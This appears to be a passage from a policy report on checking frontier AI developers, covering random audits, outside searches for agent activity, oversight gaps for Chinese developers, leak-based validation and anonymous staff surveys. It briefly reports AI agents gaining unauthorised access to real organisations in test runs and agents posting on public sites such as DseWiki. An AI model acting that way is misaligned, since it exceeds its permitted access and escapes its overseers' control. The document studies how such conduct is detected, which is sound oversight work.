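No frontier developer is known to face random safety audits. Such audits would be unpredictable, which is what makes leaks a deterrent, and would also have a known chance of detecting problems, at least those the auditor can recognise. If a company skipped a required step in 10 percent of its safety tests, an auditor who checked 30 tests at random would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one omission (1 − 0.9^30).

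Random samples work badly for rare events. Anthropic found unauthorised access to real organisations in about one in 47,000 of its test runs. An auditor who read 1,000 random runs would have about a 2 percent chance of finding a case. A 95 percent chance would require checking about 141,000 runs, as many as Anthropic searched in total. Random audits are therefore best for checking whether a company follows its own procedures, while finding rare cases of unauthorised access requires searching all the records.

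Outside searches for agent activity, like the one that found the agents on DseWiki, need no permission. They are also the most independent check, because the evidence is on public websites. But they depend on a few interested people, and they can't detect anything that happens inside a company.

A developer could help the searchers measure what they miss by giving a trusted third party a confidential list of sites where it knows its agents have posted. If the searchers found 8 of 20 listed sites without seeing the list, their detection rate for that kind of activity would be about 40 percent. No company is known to have offered this.

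### Which checks reach Chinese developers?

Most of the new checks stop at or near the borders of the United States and Europe.

| Check | Chinese developers covered? | First public result |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Possibly, if they pass its computing threshold | Annual report due from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Possibly, if they offer qualifying models there | None before 2027 |
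| EU rules | Yes under the AI Act, if they offer the most capable models in the EU | Confirmation of OpenAI's report on DseWiki |
| White House accord | No | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 |
| Evaluators with staff-like access | No known case | METR's review of the Hugging Face attack |
| Random audits | No known case | None |
| Outside searches | Yes, if their agents use the open web | Discovery of the agents on DseWiki |
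| US-China incident channel | Yes, through their government | None |

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention nationality. But California would struggle to investigate a company whose staff and computers are all in China, and outsiders often can't tell how much computing power a Chinese model needed. The EU has more leverage over companies that want European customers. No Chinese developer was among the first to sign its code of practice, but the AI Act's binding duties don't depend on signing.

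The incident channel between the American and Chinese governments came out of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Thorbecke doubts it will achieve much. During the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line, and they declined the call. The incident channel is also used only after something has gone wrong. She suggests that companies and researchers exchange information directly, because regulators may not keep up with the technology.

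Even if both governments answer, each will decide what to tell the other, so the channel would not verify anything. An American official who hears nothing from Beijing won't know whether Chinese companies have had no incidents, haven't told their government about them, or have told a government that prefers to keep quiet. The channel could still help in a crisis, for example if an agent from one country attacked a hospital in the other and the agent's developer knew how to stop it.

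Outside searches are more promising because an agent on a public website leaves traces no matter where its developer is based. But they can't show whether a Chinese company rushed its safety tests or ignored its staff, so insiders may remain the only realistic source on those subjects for some time.

### Using leaks to test the formal checks

Leaks can help a regulator test whether formal checks work, though they can't replace those checks. The regulator would keep a dated, confidential record of every shortfall that companies, auditors and evaluators had reported to it. Whenever a leak was confirmed, the regulator would see whether the shortfall was already in the record. If it was, the formal checks had caught it, even though the public didn't know. If it wasn't, the regulator would work out which check should have caught it and why that check failed.

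Suppose 12 leaks prove true over several years and the regulator already knew about nine of the shortfalls. That suggests the formal checks catch about 75 percent of the kinds of shortfall that leak. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 95 percent. But if the regulator had known about only one of the 12, even this small sample would be enough for it to be confident that the checks were missing most shortfalls of these kinds.

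The estimate could be too high or too low. An employee may go to a reporter because the formal channels ignored the problem, so leaked cases would include too many failures of those channels. But conspicuous problems are more likely both to leak and to reach an auditor, which would make the checks look better than they are. The regulator would therefore probably learn more from each missed case than from the overall percentage. If three missed cases all involved unreleased models, for instance, the evaluators should get better access to those models.

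Someone outside the regulator would have to check the comparison, since the regulator would otherwise be evaluating its own work. An independent inspector could publish the totals once a year without naming companies or describing unfixed security flaws.

The main objection to this design is that it depends on leaks but gives companies a new argument for stopping them. Once auditors and hotlines are in place, a company can tell its staff that they have no excuse for talking to reporters, and punish those who do. Leaks would then become rarer because employees were more frightened, but the regulator could easily take the decline as proof that the formal checks were working.

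Protecting employees who go to the regulator or an evaluator would help, because either could use their reports to check the company's disclosures without confidential material reaching a newspaper. But the protection would not reveal whether staff felt safe enough to use it. An anonymous survey could provide some evidence, and statisticians have a method that protects employees even if their employer sees the answers. Each person is asked whether they know of a serious shortfall that the company has not reported, and secretly tosses a coin before answering. Those who get heads answer "yes" regardless, and those who get tails answer truthfully.

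If 560 of 1,000 employees answered "yes", about 500 of those answers would come from people who flipped heads. The other 60 would come from the 500 or so who flipped tails, which suggests that about 12 percent of staff know of an unreported shortfall, give or take about six points. The survey wouldn't show how many shortfalls there were, since those employees might all know about the same one. But if that share rose over several years while the number of leaks fell, fear would explain the drop in leaks better than good auditing would.
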